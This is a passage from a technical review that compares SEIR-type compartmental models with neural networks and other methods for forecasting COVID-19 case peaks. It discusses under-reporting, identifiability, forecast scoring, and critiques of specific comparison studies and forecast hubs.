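With γ taken from other studies, the reported curve depends only on its starting level, the starting value of βS and the ratio β/ρ. Bergström, Favero and Britton (2026), in *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting*, prove that β, ρ and the initial share of susceptible people therefore cannot all be estimated from reported cases, even with perfect data.

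They give an example of two epidemics that should have the same reported curve. In the first, R0 is 1.9, 30% of people are immune at the start and authorities report 40% of infections. In the second, nobody is immune at the start, R0 is 1.14 and authorities report 24% of infections. The printed values for the second epidemic are wrong because they keep β/ρ the same but not βS. An R0 of 1.33 and a reporting rate of 28% satisfy both conditions. The theorem still holds, and a modeller who ignored immunity would still greatly underestimate R0.

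When a virus is new and everyone is susceptible, only β and ρ are unknown, and both could be worked out from a perfect record of the whole wave. Before the peak, ρ is hard to estimate because, while few people are immune, x barely changes and the curve grows at the same rate whatever ρ is. When growth slows, the cause could be immunity from many unreported cases or a fall in contact.

The reported curve determines x/γ, the number of people each case currently infects. Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen (2026) show in *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model* that this is also true of SEIR models. A modeller can therefore tell whether infections are growing without knowing ρ, as long as ρ is constant.

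They also describe how swapping the latent and recovery rates in an SEIR model gives exactly the same infectious curve if the number of susceptible people changes to match. In their example, about 80% of starting guesses led the fitting program to the swapped rates. A modeller could reject that solution because it requires the number of susceptible people to be more than twice the whole population. If the reporting rate ρ is low and unknown, this check no longer works, because a smaller susceptible population with a higher ρ fits just as well.

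If both the reporting rate ρ and the transmission rate β can change over time, even the direction of the epidemic becomes uncertain. *Inferring the spread of COVID-19* (Spannaus, Papamarkou and colleagues, 2022) fitted SIR and SEIR models of this kind to weekly cases in New York and Tennessee from March to August 2020. With a constant reporting rate, the SIR model attributed a small April dip in Tennessee's cases to lower transmission, while the version with a varying rate attributed it largely to lower reporting. Spannaus and colleagues say that no evidence favours either explanation.

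They estimated 530,411 infections in New York between 1 March and 24 May, against 383,560 reported cases. This implies a reporting rate of 72%, with a 95% interval of 43% to 95%. Even 43% seems high, because nearly half of all tests in the state were positive in early April, which suggests that many infected people were not getting tested.

Fitting more kinds of data does not necessarily solve the problem. Gallo, Frasca and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*, fitted a nine-group model to Italy's official numbers of people isolating at home, hospital patients, recoveries and deaths. They ran the fit 500 times from different starting guesses and kept the 40 results with an error of at most 1.4%. All 40 followed the official data closely but differed widely in the number of undetected infections. Gallo and colleagues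 had treated every rate in the model as unknown, and note that fixing some of them from medical studies would reduce the uncertainty.

### Evidence from outside the case counts

Antibody surveys provide the most direct estimate of ρ. Researchers can find undiagnosed past infections by testing a random sample of people. If 10% of a city of a million have antibodies and the city has reported 20,000 cases, its average reporting rate so far is 20%.

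Bergström and colleagues tested the value of surveys in 100 simulated outbreaks among 10,000 people, with a true R0 of 1.9. Surveying 1,000 people for immunity before the outbreak gave an average R0 estimate of 1.88 (standard deviation 0.09). Surveying 1,000 people at the peak, to find what share of current infections had been reported, gave 1.82 (standard deviation 0.29). The second survey was less precise because fewer people were infectious at the peak than had been immune at the start. Both estimates used the final size of the outbreak, so they would have come too late to forecast its peak. The simulations also kept the reporting rate ρ constant, and tracking a changing rate would probably take several surveys.

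Researchers can roughly estimate ρ from deaths if they know what share of infected people die. *Modelling COVID-19 contagion* infers infections from deaths because authorities nearly always report them. When Afonso and colleagues made their forecast, Brazil had about 310,000 reported cases and nearly 20,000 deaths. If 1.2% of infected people die, as Carletti and colleagues assumed, those deaths imply 1.7 million infections and a reporting rate of about 19%. Their margin of error for the fatality rate, from 0.7% to 1.7%, gives a reporting rate between 11% and 26%. The true reporting rate was probably lower than these estimates, because many recently infected people had not yet died and, as Afonso and colleagues note, some deaths entered the records late.

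Hospital data arrive sooner than death data and depend less on testing policy. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* found that Italian hospital and intensive care occupancy grew at similar rates to confirmed cases early in the epidemic, which suggests that ρ was not changing fast. If cases grow much faster than admissions, the cause may be rising reporting or a shift towards younger patients. Admissions become less reliable when full hospitals turn people away.

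Wastewater contains virus from people who never take a test. Alhassan, Karami and colleagues (2025) cite an analysis of 189 US treatment plants in *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data*, in which virus levels rose 2 to 12 days before hospital admissions. The US measure compares each site with its own baseline, so it can help date a peak but cannot give the number of infections by itself. Its relation to cases also varies with place, variant and amount of testing. In September 2020, after the first wave, the national network still had only 209 sites. By December 2022 it had more than 1,500, covering about 47% of the population.

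### Scoring a forecast against reported cases

Researchers usually score case forecasts against reported cases, because nobody knows the true number of infections. An accurate forecast of infections can therefore score worse than a forecast that anticipates changes in testing. In the invented example below, infections peak in week 2, but reported cases peak in week 3 because testing is increasing. Both forecasts are made in week 1. The SEIR model predicts infections perfectly but assumes that the reporting rate will stay at 10%, while the neural network has learned the upward trend in reported cases.

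| Week | Infections | Reporting rate | Reported cases | SEIR forecast of reported cases | Neural forecast of reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 10% | 4,000 | | |
| 2 | **50,000** | 12% | 6,000 | **5,000** | 5,500 |
| 3 | 45,000 | 16% | **7,200** | 4,500 | **7,000** |
| 4 | 35,000 | 20% | 7,000 | 3,500 | 6,800 |
| 5 | 25,000 | 22% | 5,500 | 2,500 | 6,000 |
| Average miss | | | | 2,550 | 350 |

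The SEIR forecast's error is seven times the neural forecast's, and dividing both by the error of a no-change baseline would not change the ranking. The neural forecast is better for a laboratory that has to order tests, but the SEIR forecast would be more useful to a hospital, because admissions depend on infections, which peak a week before the neural forecast's peak.

A modeller can always blame an SEIR model's poor score on reported cases on unreported infections, but that claim means little without an antibody survey or other independent evidence. An SEIR model can also score well while overestimating infections if it assumes too low a reporting rate, because the two errors offset each other in the predicted case count.

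Letting ρ vary in the model may improve forecasts of reported cases, but the evidence is thin. Spannaus and colleagues made four forecasts for the week starting 31 August 2020, one SIR and one SEIR forecast for each of two states. Varying ρ brought the average forecast closer to the reported number in three of the four, and the ranges were narrower overall. But Tennessee changed its definition of an active case on 3 September, during the test week, which they say cut the reported number by about 20,000 in one day.

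### Delayed and revised counts

Reporting delays can create false peaks when cases are sorted by the date symptoms began. Suppose 1,000 people fall ill every day, and the authorities hear of 40% of them within a day, 70% within two days, 90% within three days and all within four. The chart will show 1,000, 900, 700 and 400 cases for the latest four days, although the true number is still 1,000 a day. A model fitted to these counts without correction will wrongly show that the wave has peaked. Forecasters can correct for this by estimating how many cases have yet to be reported, which is called nowcasting. Sorting cases by report date avoids the false drop, but the counts then reflect infections from days or weeks earlier.

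Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, checked whether data problems explained why many case forecasts in the US Forecast Hub performed poorly. They first removed every week in which the count available in April 2022 differed from the one originally reported, and the results were essentially unchanged. They then removed weeks with unusually high or low daily counts, about 3% of the total, along with the week after each one, and this also made little difference.

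These checks suggest that later corrections and isolated spikes were not the main reason for the forecasters' errors, but they do not test for under-reporting. An infected person who never took a test is missing from both the original count and the revised one. If a state reported 1,000 cases in a week and never changed the number, that week stayed in the analysis whether the state had 2,000 infections or 20,000. Neither check would detect a gradual fall in ρ, for example as people switched to home tests. Lopez and colleagues note that home testing and changes in the definition of a case may have affected the forecasts in other ways. Removing a revised week from the scoring also does not correct the forecasts for later weeks, because the teams had already used the original figure as input.

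## Studies that tested both kinds of model on the same outbreak

A fair comparison of an SEIR-type model and a neural network would give both the same data up to the same date and test their forecasts of the same quantity on the same later days. Several studies ran both kinds of model on one outbreak and reported which was more accurate, but in most of them one model had newer data or extra information about what happened next.

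### The February 2020 peak in China

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Modified SEIR and AI prediction of the epidemics trend of COVID-19 in China*, ran a modified SEIR model alongside an LSTM trained on data from the 2003 SARS outbreak. The SARS data covered a complete wave, which China's COVID-19 data did not yet do. But it was a single wave of a different disease, so the network could easily have learned the wrong pattern for how fast cases rise and fall.

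Hu, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting and Evaluating Multiple Interventions for COVID-19 Worldwide*, compared that SEIR model with a modified autoencoder, a neural network that first learns to compress its input and rebuild it. They trained the network on daily new cases in 152 countries from 20 January to 16 March 2020. It forecast the next day's count from eight days of counts and a number between 0 and 1 for the strength of public health measures. For longer forecasts, they fed its outputs back in as inputs.

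| | SEIR model | Autoencoder | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in new cases | 7 February | 5 February | 5 February |
| New cases on that day | 4,169 | 5,236 | 5,229 |
| Total cases at the end | 122,122 | 83,103 | 84,338 by 2 May |

The autoencoder's peak was fitted rather than forecast, because its training data ran until 40 days after 5 February and included the peak. Hu and colleagues also give China the same peak in three scenarios that differ only in what happens after 16 March. The autoencoder missed the peak by seven cases, but that is very weak evidence of how well it could forecast a peak it had not been trained on.

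The SEIR model's peak is harder to classify because Hu and colleagues do not give the date on which its data ended. The model's total of 122,122 must be a projection, since China had reported nothing close to that number. Its figure for 7 February was very near the 4,158 cases reported that day, but it got the height of the peak wrong because it missed the higher counts on the two previous days. Reported cases peaked on 5 February only if one excludes the much larger jump a week later, when Hubei changed its case definition.

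The autoencoder did forecast the final total, but most of those cases had already been reported. China had 81,077 cases on 16 March, so using that number as the forecast would have given an error of 3.9%, compared with the autoencoder's 1.5%. The network predicted 2,026 further cases and there were 3,261, so it missed 38% of the remaining cases. The forecast also depends on the scenario chosen. It is 83,103 if complete measures begin one week after 16 March, 91,305 if they begin after two weeks and 127,241 after three. The last figure is further from the actual total than the SEIR model's. Hu and colleagues had good reason to choose the first scenario for China, where strict measures were already in force.

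Most other countries had not yet reached their peak, so their forecast dates depended on when they were assumed to introduce complete measures. If they did so after one, two, three or four weeks, worldwide new cases would peak on 28 March, 3 April, 10 April or 17 April, respectively. This network therefore required the same kind of guess about human behaviour as an SEIR model. In the one-week scenario, the United States outbreak ends in June with 83,921 cases, but the country had more than 1.1 million by 2 May. It never adopted such measures, so the scenario did not help predict the American peak.

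### Next-day forecasts of cumulative cases

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting and analyzing the COVID-19 epidemic in China*, came closer to an equal test. They forecast the next day's cumulative confirmed cases with an SEIRD model, an LSTM and a regression whose coefficients vary by place, refitting the SEIRD model every day. They applied the LSTM only to Zhejiang, Guangdong, Beijing and Shanghai, tuned its settings separately for each, and gave it an estimate of how many infected people had arrived from Wuhan.

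They report average errors of 1.70% for the SEIRD model, 1.51% for the LSTM and 3.44% for the regression, with no significant difference between any two. The SEIRD average includes Wuhan, for which the LSTM made no forecast. There is also a slip in their comparison table. The SEIRD errors for 14 February sit one row too low, so that Beijing has Wuhan's error, Shanghai has Beijing's, and so on. Putting them back and keeping only the four shared regions gives these averages:

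| Forecast for | SEIRD | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| 14 February | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 25 February | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| All three dates | 1.45% | 1.51% |

The correction reverses the models' ranking, but the difference between them is trivial either way. The more accurate model also changes from one date to the next. With only 12 pairs of errors, a significance test could easily miss a real difference, so the result does not show that the models are equally good.

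The cumulative case count was also too easy a target. It never falls, so it has no peak, and it hardly changes once an outbreak fades. In the four regions, totals rose by an average of about 0.5% a day between 14 and 25 February. Repeating the previous day's total would have been about as accurate over that period as the LSTM was on 25 February. On that day the LSTM's error for Zhejiang was 1.33% of 1,205 cases, or 16 cases, while the province had been adding fewer than five a day.

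In *Prediction of COVID-19 epidemic situation via fine-tuned IndRNN*, Hong, Fan and colleagues (2021) compared several neural networks on weekly cumulative counts and reached an error of 0.05% for deaths in China. The country had already recorded 4,648 deaths by July 2020 and added very few in the following months, so the cumulative count barely changed and was easy to forecast.

Daily counts are a harder test. *Model-based analysis of the incidence trends and transmission dynamics of COVID-19* used daily new infections from Omicron outbreaks in four Chinese cities. An LSTM was more accurate than a seven-group transmission model in the vast majority of cases, and a standard statistical method was the least accurate. The study was retrospective.

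Feng, Feng and colleagues (2021) report in *Prediction of the COVID-19 epidemic trends based on SEIR and AI models* that both their models predicted peaks and sizes effectively. But they used the SEIR model for Wuhan and the neural approach for the rest of China. Wuhan's outbreak started earlier and was far larger, so the results cannot be used to rank the two models.

### Known lockdown dates in the Benelux countries

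Šušteršič, Blagojević and colleagues (2021), in *Epidemiological Predictive Modeling of COVID-19 Infection*, applied an SEIRD model and an LSTM to Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg from 15 March 2020 to 15 March 2021. They concluded that both could predict several peaks. Their root mean squared errors for Belgium seem to favour the SEIRD model, except on deaths:

| Belgium | SEIRD | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
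| Infections | 241 (mild cases) | 536 (all reported cases) |
| Hospital patients | 7 | 20 |
| Intensive care patients | 0.6 | 39 |
| Deaths | 49 (running total) | 9 (per day) |

Two of the four rows compare different quantities, and the two columns come from different kinds of test. For the SEIRD model, the researchers divided the year into periods with steady restrictions and modelled each separately. In each period they multiplied transmission by 1 − ψ, choosing ψ to match the measures in force. For Belgium, ψ was 0.9 after the March lockdown, 0.7 in June and July, 0.4 from 31 July to 16 October and 0.8 for the rest of the year.

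These values largely determine when infections in the model peak. While few people are immune, infections grow only if (1 − ψ)·R0 is above 1. The researchers cite an R0 between 2 and 2.5, so ψ must be below 0.5 at the low end of that range and below 0.6 at the high end. After the first lockdown, infections in the model can therefore grow only between 31 July and 16 October, and they start to fall soon afterwards. The model describes the autumn wave well because the researchers gave it the date when Belgium brought back restrictions, 16 October, which a forecaster in August 2020 would not have known.

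The LSTM had a harder task. Šušteršič and colleagues first trained it on 50 days and tested it on the next 50, then repeated this with longer training periods until the last test covered about 100 days. The errors in the table are averages over five such tests. To see whether the network could predict a second peak from the first, they also trained it on Belgian data up to about 20 October 2020 and tested it on the following months. The forecast followed the smoothed curve closely, but Šušteršič and colleagues do not say how many days ahead each forecast was, or whether the network received observed counts during the test. If it did, the close fit may only show that it could predict the next day. For the Netherlands, the network correctly predicted when hospital and intensive care patients would peak, but its predictions of the peaks' heights were less accurate.

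An SEIRD model can predict the timing of a peak reasonably well from data that end before it. *Monitoring Italian COVID-19 spread by a forced SEIRD model* fitted two versions to data from 24 February to 27 March 2020 and then projected infections to late June. In Emilia-Romagna, both versions predicted the peak within three days of the real date but overestimated its height by 70% to 90%. In Lombardy, one version got the date right but overestimated the height by 137%, and the other predicted a peak that was 21 days early and somewhat too low. The study did not test a neural network, but its errors are a more realistic guide to how well SEIRD models could forecast a peak in advance than the close Belgian curves.

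### Malaysia's forecast summer peak

Alsayed, Sadir and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction of Epidemic Peak and Infected Cases for COVID-19 Disease in Malaysia*, predicted the peak with an SEIR model extended to include deaths, and forecast five days ahead with a neuro-fuzzy system, which combines a neural network with if–then rules.

The SEIR model was fitted to data up to 5 April 2020, when Malaysia had 3,662 cases. It predicted a peak on 26 July (range 12 July to 11 August), with about 258,000 identified people infectious at once. Malaysia had recorded only about 9,000 cases in total by early August, and new cases in late July were mostly below 30 a day. A much larger wave came in the autumn.

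The forecast failed because it kept transmission constant during a lockdown. Kuniya's forecast for Japan, which used a similar method, failed for much the same reason. There were already signs that this assumption was wrong. At the fitted rates, infections grow by about 6% a day, so new cases should have more than doubled in two weeks, but they had stayed at around 170 a day for the last two weeks of the data. Alsayed and colleagues also simulated a 25% cut in transmission lasting two or three months, but this only moved the peak to 26 August or 9 September.

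They also made two mistakes with the other rates. They estimated the share of infections Malaysia was identifying by dividing confirmed cases by the number of people tested, but that gives the share of tests that were positive, 8.4%. They also divided deaths by cases and used the result, 1.6%, as a daily death rate. At that rate, about 14% of infectious people in the model would die.

The neuro-fuzzy system was trained on ten days of cumulative cases, 22 to 31 March, and forecast those for 1 to 5 April with an average error of 2.45%. Its only input was the day number. Cases were rising steadily by about 170 a day, so a straight line would probably have been about as accurate. Alsayed and colleagues state that the system cannot predict the peak. Its small error and the SEIR model's much larger one come from very different tasks, so they don't show which model is better.

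### A daily baseline against a frozen forecast

Satwani and Mishra (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of mathematical, machine learning, and hybrid modeling approaches*, used a much longer test period. They trained models for India, the United States, Italy and Japan on daily cases up to 29 July 2022 and tested them on the next 223 days. They compared five methods: an SEIR model, a hybrid with a learned transmission rate, a hybrid with a learned correction to the SEIR forecast, a no-change baseline, and a random forest. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, is a machine-learning method but not a neural network.

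The table shows the root mean squared error in cases per day, with the error in the peak date in brackets.

| | India | United States | Italy | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIR | 5,699 (0 days) | 32,581 (0 days) | 19,065 (0 days) | 90,191 (22 days) |
| Hybrid with learned transmission | 5,699 (0 days) | 32,670 (0 days) | 19,067 (0 days) | 90,027 (22 days) |
| Hybrid with learned correction | 4,958 (2 days) | 31,252 (0 days) | 18,532 (0 days) | 89,435 (22 days) |
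| Random forest | 6,142 (0 days) | 34,355 (1 day) | 8,480 (120 days) | 98,502 (184 days) |
| No-change baseline | **430** (0 days) | **3,328** (0 days) | **1,733** (0 days) | **4,753** (1 day) |

The baseline performed best everywhere by a wide margin, but its task was far easier. It used the previous day's value to forecast only one day ahead. The SEIR model kept its last transmission rate from July 2022 for the whole test, so by the end it was forecasting more than seven months ahead. The newest count available to the random forest was a week old.

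The smoothing gave the baseline a further advantage. Satwani and Mishra replaced each day's count with a seven-day average centred on that day. The previous day's average therefore includes counts from the day being forecast and the two days after it, which would not have been available in time for a real forecast.

The zero errors for the peak date don't show skill either. The baseline should be one day late at any real peak, as it was in Japan. Its zero error elsewhere implies that cases were highest on the first day of the test, so any forecast that was also highest on that day would have had zero error. The SEIR forecast for India was close to zero throughout, with an average error of 100%, yet its peak-date error was zero. Only Japan's summer wave tested whether the models could predict a peak, and all except the baseline missed it by at least three weeks.

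In India, the no-change baseline beat the SEIR model because the baseline was updated daily. The SEIR forecast was close to zero, so its printed average error of 3,122 is also the average number of cases per day. Its other scores imply that daily cases had a standard deviation of about 4,770. Since counts cannot be negative, that average and spread mean the highest day, which was the first, had at least 10,400 cases. A no-change forecast frozen at the start of the test, as the SEIR model was, would have had a root mean squared error of at least 8,700, worse than the SEIR model's 5,699.

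### Differences among SEIR-type models

A comparison between the two kinds of model also depends on which SEIR-type model the researchers choose. *Systematic Comparison of Different Compartmental Models for Predicting COVID-19 Progression* (2025) tested four of them on US data, without a neural network. The simplest was SIR. SEIRD adds exposure and death, SEAIRD adds people without symptoms, and SIDARTHE, here in a simplified form, also separates severe cases. The researchers started each model at five dates and ran it for 120 days. They chose rates that gave an R0 between 1.2 and 1.6, except in SEAIRD, which they fitted to the data. The errors in the peak date, in days, were:

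| Model | From March 2020 | From July 2020 | From November 2020 | From April 2021 | From November 2021 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | 0 | 29 | 7 | 81 | 23 | 28 |
| SEIRD | 12 | 0 | 46 | 59 | 64 | 36 |
| SEAIRD | 0 | 0 | 8 | 15 | 79 | **20** |
| SIDARTHE | 0 | 22 | 11 | 72 | 5 | 22 |

The researchers conclude that simpler models often predict peaks better, and their summary rates SIR high on timing and SEAIRD low. Their own figures do not support this, since SEAIRD has the lowest average error, although that average depends heavily on a few large misses. No model is reliable across all five periods.

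Some of the small errors are probably artifacts of the 120-day window. With the chosen rates, infections in the SIR model grow by 6% a day, and from March 2020 the model stayed far below the real numbers. It could not have run out of susceptible people by late June, so its highest value must fall on the last day. US infections were climbing into the summer wave by then, so the observed maximum would also fall at the end of the window. Similarly, the researchers say that SIDARTHE failed to predict a peak in the winter of 2020–21, yet its error in the table is only 11 days.

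In July 2021, SIR overestimated current infections by 14.8 million on average, while SIDARTHE overestimated them by about 0.2 million. None of the main model versions included vaccination. A neural network could therefore look excellent or mediocre depending on which SEIR-type model it was compared with.

### Hindsight, tuning and newer data

The Chinese studies allow a rough test of how much the autoencoder benefited from having later data. Liu and colleagues used their SEIRD model with data up to 5 March 2020 to project the final number of cases in China, excluding imported ones, and got about 83,000. The autoencoder, with 11 more days of data, gave 83,103. The earlier SEIR model missed the reported total by about 36,500 more cases than the autoencoder did, but this gap disappears when an SEIR-type model has data from March.

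The design of the SEIRD model may also have helped. Its transmission rate falls by a fixed proportion each day, which suited a country where control measures were working but also forces the modelled epidemic to end. By 5 March the wave was nearly over in any case. The test shows that the published gap is poor evidence that the network forecasts better, but it does not show that an SEIRD model would have matched the autoencoder in January.

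Frequent refitting can matter more than the choice of model. Before the Omicron wave, the SEAIRD model in *Systematic Comparison of Different Compartmental Models for Predicting COVID-19 Progression* missed the peak by 79 days when the researchers fitted it once. When they refitted it every five days, its forecast peaked at nearly the right time and height. But each of those forecasts covered at most five days, so the model could follow the wave without predicting it from the start.

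The effect of unequal tuning is harder to assess, because no study put equal effort into tuning both models and then varied that effort. Liu and colleagues tuned the LSTM by region and refitted the SEIRD model daily, and the two models almost tied. Satwani and Mishra fixed the random forest's settings in advance, which may have made it somewhat less accurate. But better tuning is very unlikely to have closed the five- to twenty-fold gap between the random forest and a baseline that had much newer data.

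In the three studies where one method clearly won on the main scores, the winner also had better information: the autoencoder had data from after the peak, the Benelux SEIRD model had the lockdown dates, and the no-change baseline had daily updates. The Omicron study may be an exception, since all its models took daily infections as input. The other results don't show whether a method won because it was a better model or because it had better information.

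The table below gives the winner on each part of the peak. None of these studies scored how long infections lasted after it.

| | Had the peak passed when the data ended? | Timing | Height | Post-peak persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (Hu and colleagues) | Yes, for the autoencoder | Autoencoder, but from a fit | Autoencoder, but from a fit | Not measured |
| China (Liu and colleagues) | Not for the first forecast date | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
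| Benelux (Šušteršič and colleagues) | Yes for the SEIRD model; no for the LSTM's second-wave test in Belgium | Not measured, only judged by eye | Not measured, only judged by eye | Not measured |
| Malaysia (Alsayed and colleagues) | No, not the forecast summer peak | No contest; only SEIR gave a date, and it was wrong | No contest; SEIR was far too high | Not measured |
| Four countries (Satwani and Mishra) | No in Japan; elsewhere cases were already falling | Baseline in Japan, with daily updates; SEIR beat the random forest | Not measured | Not measured |

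## What real-time forecasts showed

Forecasts published before a wave peaks cannot draw on later data, so they avoid the main problem with the comparisons above. In *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021) used such forecasts to test how well models predicted when daily deaths would peak. Of the 386 models they screened, only seven covered at least five countries, forecast deaths at least four weeks ahead and had dated copies of past forecasts online.

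### Seven models' forecasts of peak dates

Friedman and colleagues smoothed the curve of daily deaths for each country and US state and marked the peaks. They then compared each peak date with the forecasts issued after deaths began to rise and at least a week before the peak.

| Forecast issued before the peak | Median error in the peak date | Error from naming the day of the forecast as the peak |
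|---|---|---|
| 7–13 days | 8 days | 7–13 days |
| 42–48 days | 20 days | 42–48 days |
| 56–62 days | 29 days | 56–62 days |

The last column, added for comparison, shows the error from always predicting that deaths are peaking today. One week ahead, the models were hardly better than this baseline. At longer range they were much better than the baseline, but with an error of 29 days a hospital would not know which month to prepare for.

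Six weeks ahead, the median error in peak timing ranged from 15 days for SIkJalpha, a University of Southern California model, to 34 days for a model from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Forecasts were only slightly better for later peaks, with a median error of 16 days compared with 19 days for first peaks. They also tended to put the peak too early, by a median of 8 days for first peaks and 7 days for later ones.

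How Friedman and colleagues selected peaks may explain part of this early bias. They included a forecast made eight weeks before a peak only if deaths had already begun to rise, so all the eight-week results come from slow waves. Suppose waves take four, six or eight weeks to rise, and a forecaster always predicts six. The forecasts made eight weeks before a peak then all come from eight-week waves, and each predicts the peak two weeks too early. Slow waves also contribute more forecasts to the overall figures than quick ones.

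Choosing peaks after the event also leaves out false alarms. A forecast did not count as an error if it predicted a peak in a place where deaths never rose and fell clearly enough to produce one. The results therefore show how well the models predicted the timing of peaks that did occur, which is easier than predicting whether a peak would occur. In the autumn of 2020, many models without seasonal effects forecast flat or falling deaths for the winter and missed large waves in the Northern Hemisphere.

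*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* avoided such choices by telling teams the scoring criteria in advance, but it scored forecasts of weekly counts over only ten weeks.

Friedman and colleagues were members of IHME's forecasting team, and IHME's model was one of the seven they compared. They published their code and data, and their model did not have the lowest timing error at six weeks. IHME changed its method twice in the spring of 2020, first from a fitted curve to a curve combined with an SEIR model, and then to a different combination, so its results reflect the work of a modelling group more than the performance of a single model.

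Five of the seven models were SEIR-type, including UCLA's, which used machine learning to choose its parameters. The other two were SIkJalpha, an epidemiological model with infection rates that change over time, and the Los Alamos National Laboratory model, which projected a changing growth rate. The study gives the best direct evidence on peak timing, but because none of the models was purely neural, it cannot show whether a neural network would have done better.

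### Case forecasts in the United States

The US Forecast Hub also included machine-learning models. Lopez and colleagues scored 9.7 million of its case forecasts, most of them for individual counties. Twenty-four teams made these forecasts between July 2020 and December 2021, predicting cases one to four weeks ahead.

Only 7 of 22 teams forecast state-level cases with a better weighted interval score (WIS) than the no-change baseline, and 11 did so for national cases. These counts do not support the statement in the paper's abstract that most case forecasts were better than the baseline. Most teams did beat the baseline when forecasting deaths, which lag behind reported cases.

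Six entries beat the baseline both nationally and for states. Two of them, the hub's own and LNQ-ens1, were ensembles, which combine several forecasts into one. The others were SIkJalpha, the Los Alamos growth model, CU-select and Microsoft's DeepSTIA.

DeepSTIA may not have been a purely neural model. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a similarly named Microsoft entry, DeepST, combined parts of an SEIR model with machine learning. If DeepSTIA had a similar design, its result would count as a success for hybrid models rather than for neural networks alone.

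LNQ-ens1 had the best results on most measures. It combined three machine-learning models, and its developers weighted them by hand each week according to how well each had done the week before. But its forecasts covered only about two-thirds of the period and ended in June 2021, before the Delta wave.

Most teams' prediction intervals were too narrow. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic level. LNQ-ens1 was the only entry whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes for the country, states and counties alike. The least reliable entry's 95% intervals contained as few as 23% of outcomes.

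To see how accuracy changed during a wave, Lopez and colleagues estimated how many people each case was infecting in each state and week. They classified a week as increasing if this number was above 1 with 90% probability, and as decreasing if it was below 1 with the same probability. They counted the weeks between a rise and a fall as the peak. Like identifying the peaks in the Friedman study, this classification requires later data.

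Most teams' forecasts were worst when cases were rising and next worst when cases were falling. Their forecasts were better around peaks, but so were the no-change baseline's, so this is weak evidence of skill.

Forecasts often showed continued growth at the peak. Lopez and colleagues counted a forecast as increasing if its whole 50% interval lay above the latest reported number of cases. Teams made increasing forecasts more often for peak weeks than for weeks in the growth phase. Yet most teams forecast too few cases for the peak.

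These findings are compatible because many of the forecasts were made several weeks ahead. Suppose a state has 1,000 cases a week and will peak at 2,000 in three weeks. A forecast of 1,400 for the peak week counts as increasing and correctly predicts a rise from the latest count, but it is much too low. An increasing forecast for a peak week therefore doesn't always mean that the model missed the turning point.

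After the peak, teams generally forecast too many cases. For example, the hub's national forecasts from January 2021 missed a large fall in cases. These errors suggest that forecasters often expected waves to last longer than they did.

Forecasts failed most during rapid growth. In the early phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it published, the actual numbers were outside the 95% interval in most places, even for forecasts one week ahead.

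Lopez and colleagues could not determine which type of model was responsible for good results, because teams joined and left at different times, changed their methods and often described them in only a few lines. Even for LNQ-ens1, they could not tell whether the advantage came from one of its three models, the data or the weekly manual adjustments.

### Does the type of model matter?

Chharia and colleagues sorted 51 entries in the US hub into classes and measured the average percentage error of national case forecasts made four weeks ahead, from July 2020 to January 2022. About two-thirds of the entries did worse than a no-change baseline, and about one-third did worse than a straight line through the recent trend.

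| Wave | No-change error | Most accurate entry | Entries that beat both baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2020 | 31% | Columbia_UNC-SurvCon, epidemiological (14%) | 3 epidemiological, 1 hybrid |
| September 2020–February 2021 | 37% | IQVIA, machine learning (5%) | 4 epidemiological, 2 machine learning, 2 hybrid, 5 ensembles |
| February–July 2021 | 74% | SIkJalpha, hybrid (32%) | 12 epidemiological, 3 machine learning, 4 hybrid, 8 ensembles, 5 other |
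| July 2021–January 2022 | 47% | Los Alamos, other (28%) | 6 epidemiological, 1 machine learning, 2 hybrid, 7 ensembles, 1 other |

Many of the entries that beat both baselines were epidemiological models, partly because so many of these models took part. IQVIA's 5% figure comes from a short period in which cases never changed direction, so it can't be used to judge peak forecasts.

Among models that beat a baseline, epidemiological and machine-learning models had almost the same reported average error in the first three waves: 31% and 32% in the first, 45% and 44% in the second, and 63% for both in the third. In the fourth wave, the reported averages were 92% for epidemiological models and 44% for machine-learning models. This large gap is probably an error, because the baselines' errors in that wave were 47% and 48%, so models that beat a baseline could not have averaged 92%.

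The average errors for hybrids are also misleading, because one very bad model can greatly raise the average error of a small class. In the third wave, the most accurate model was a hybrid, yet the average hybrid error was 1,421%.

Researchers also disagree about which class a model belongs to. Chharia and colleagues count SIkJalpha as a hybrid because it uses machine learning to estimate its parameters, while Friedman and colleagues call it an epidemiological model. SIkJalpha performed so well that moving it from one class to another could change which class looks best.

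Chharia and colleagues conclude that no type of model was inherently better. They plotted forecast peaks against actual ones and observed that the models as a group tended to approach the correct peak, though many lagged the rise by several weeks. They did not calculate an average timing error for each type.

A fair comparison also has to allow for how hard each forecast was. Forecasting for one country during a quiet summer is easier than forecasting for 32 countries during Omicron. In *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy*, Sherratt, Grah and colleagues (2025) studied 181,851 forecasts of cases and deaths by 47 models in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub between March 2021 and March 2023. They adjusted for the country and date, whether infections were rising or falling, how far ahead each forecast was made, and differences between individual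 models.

The forecasts were scored on a logarithmic scale, so predicting 200 cases when there were 100 was penalized about as much as predicting 20,000 when there were 10,000. Some types of model seemed better than others before adjustment, but there was little systematic difference afterwards. Models built for a single country did slightly better than those covering several, though the evidence for this was weak.

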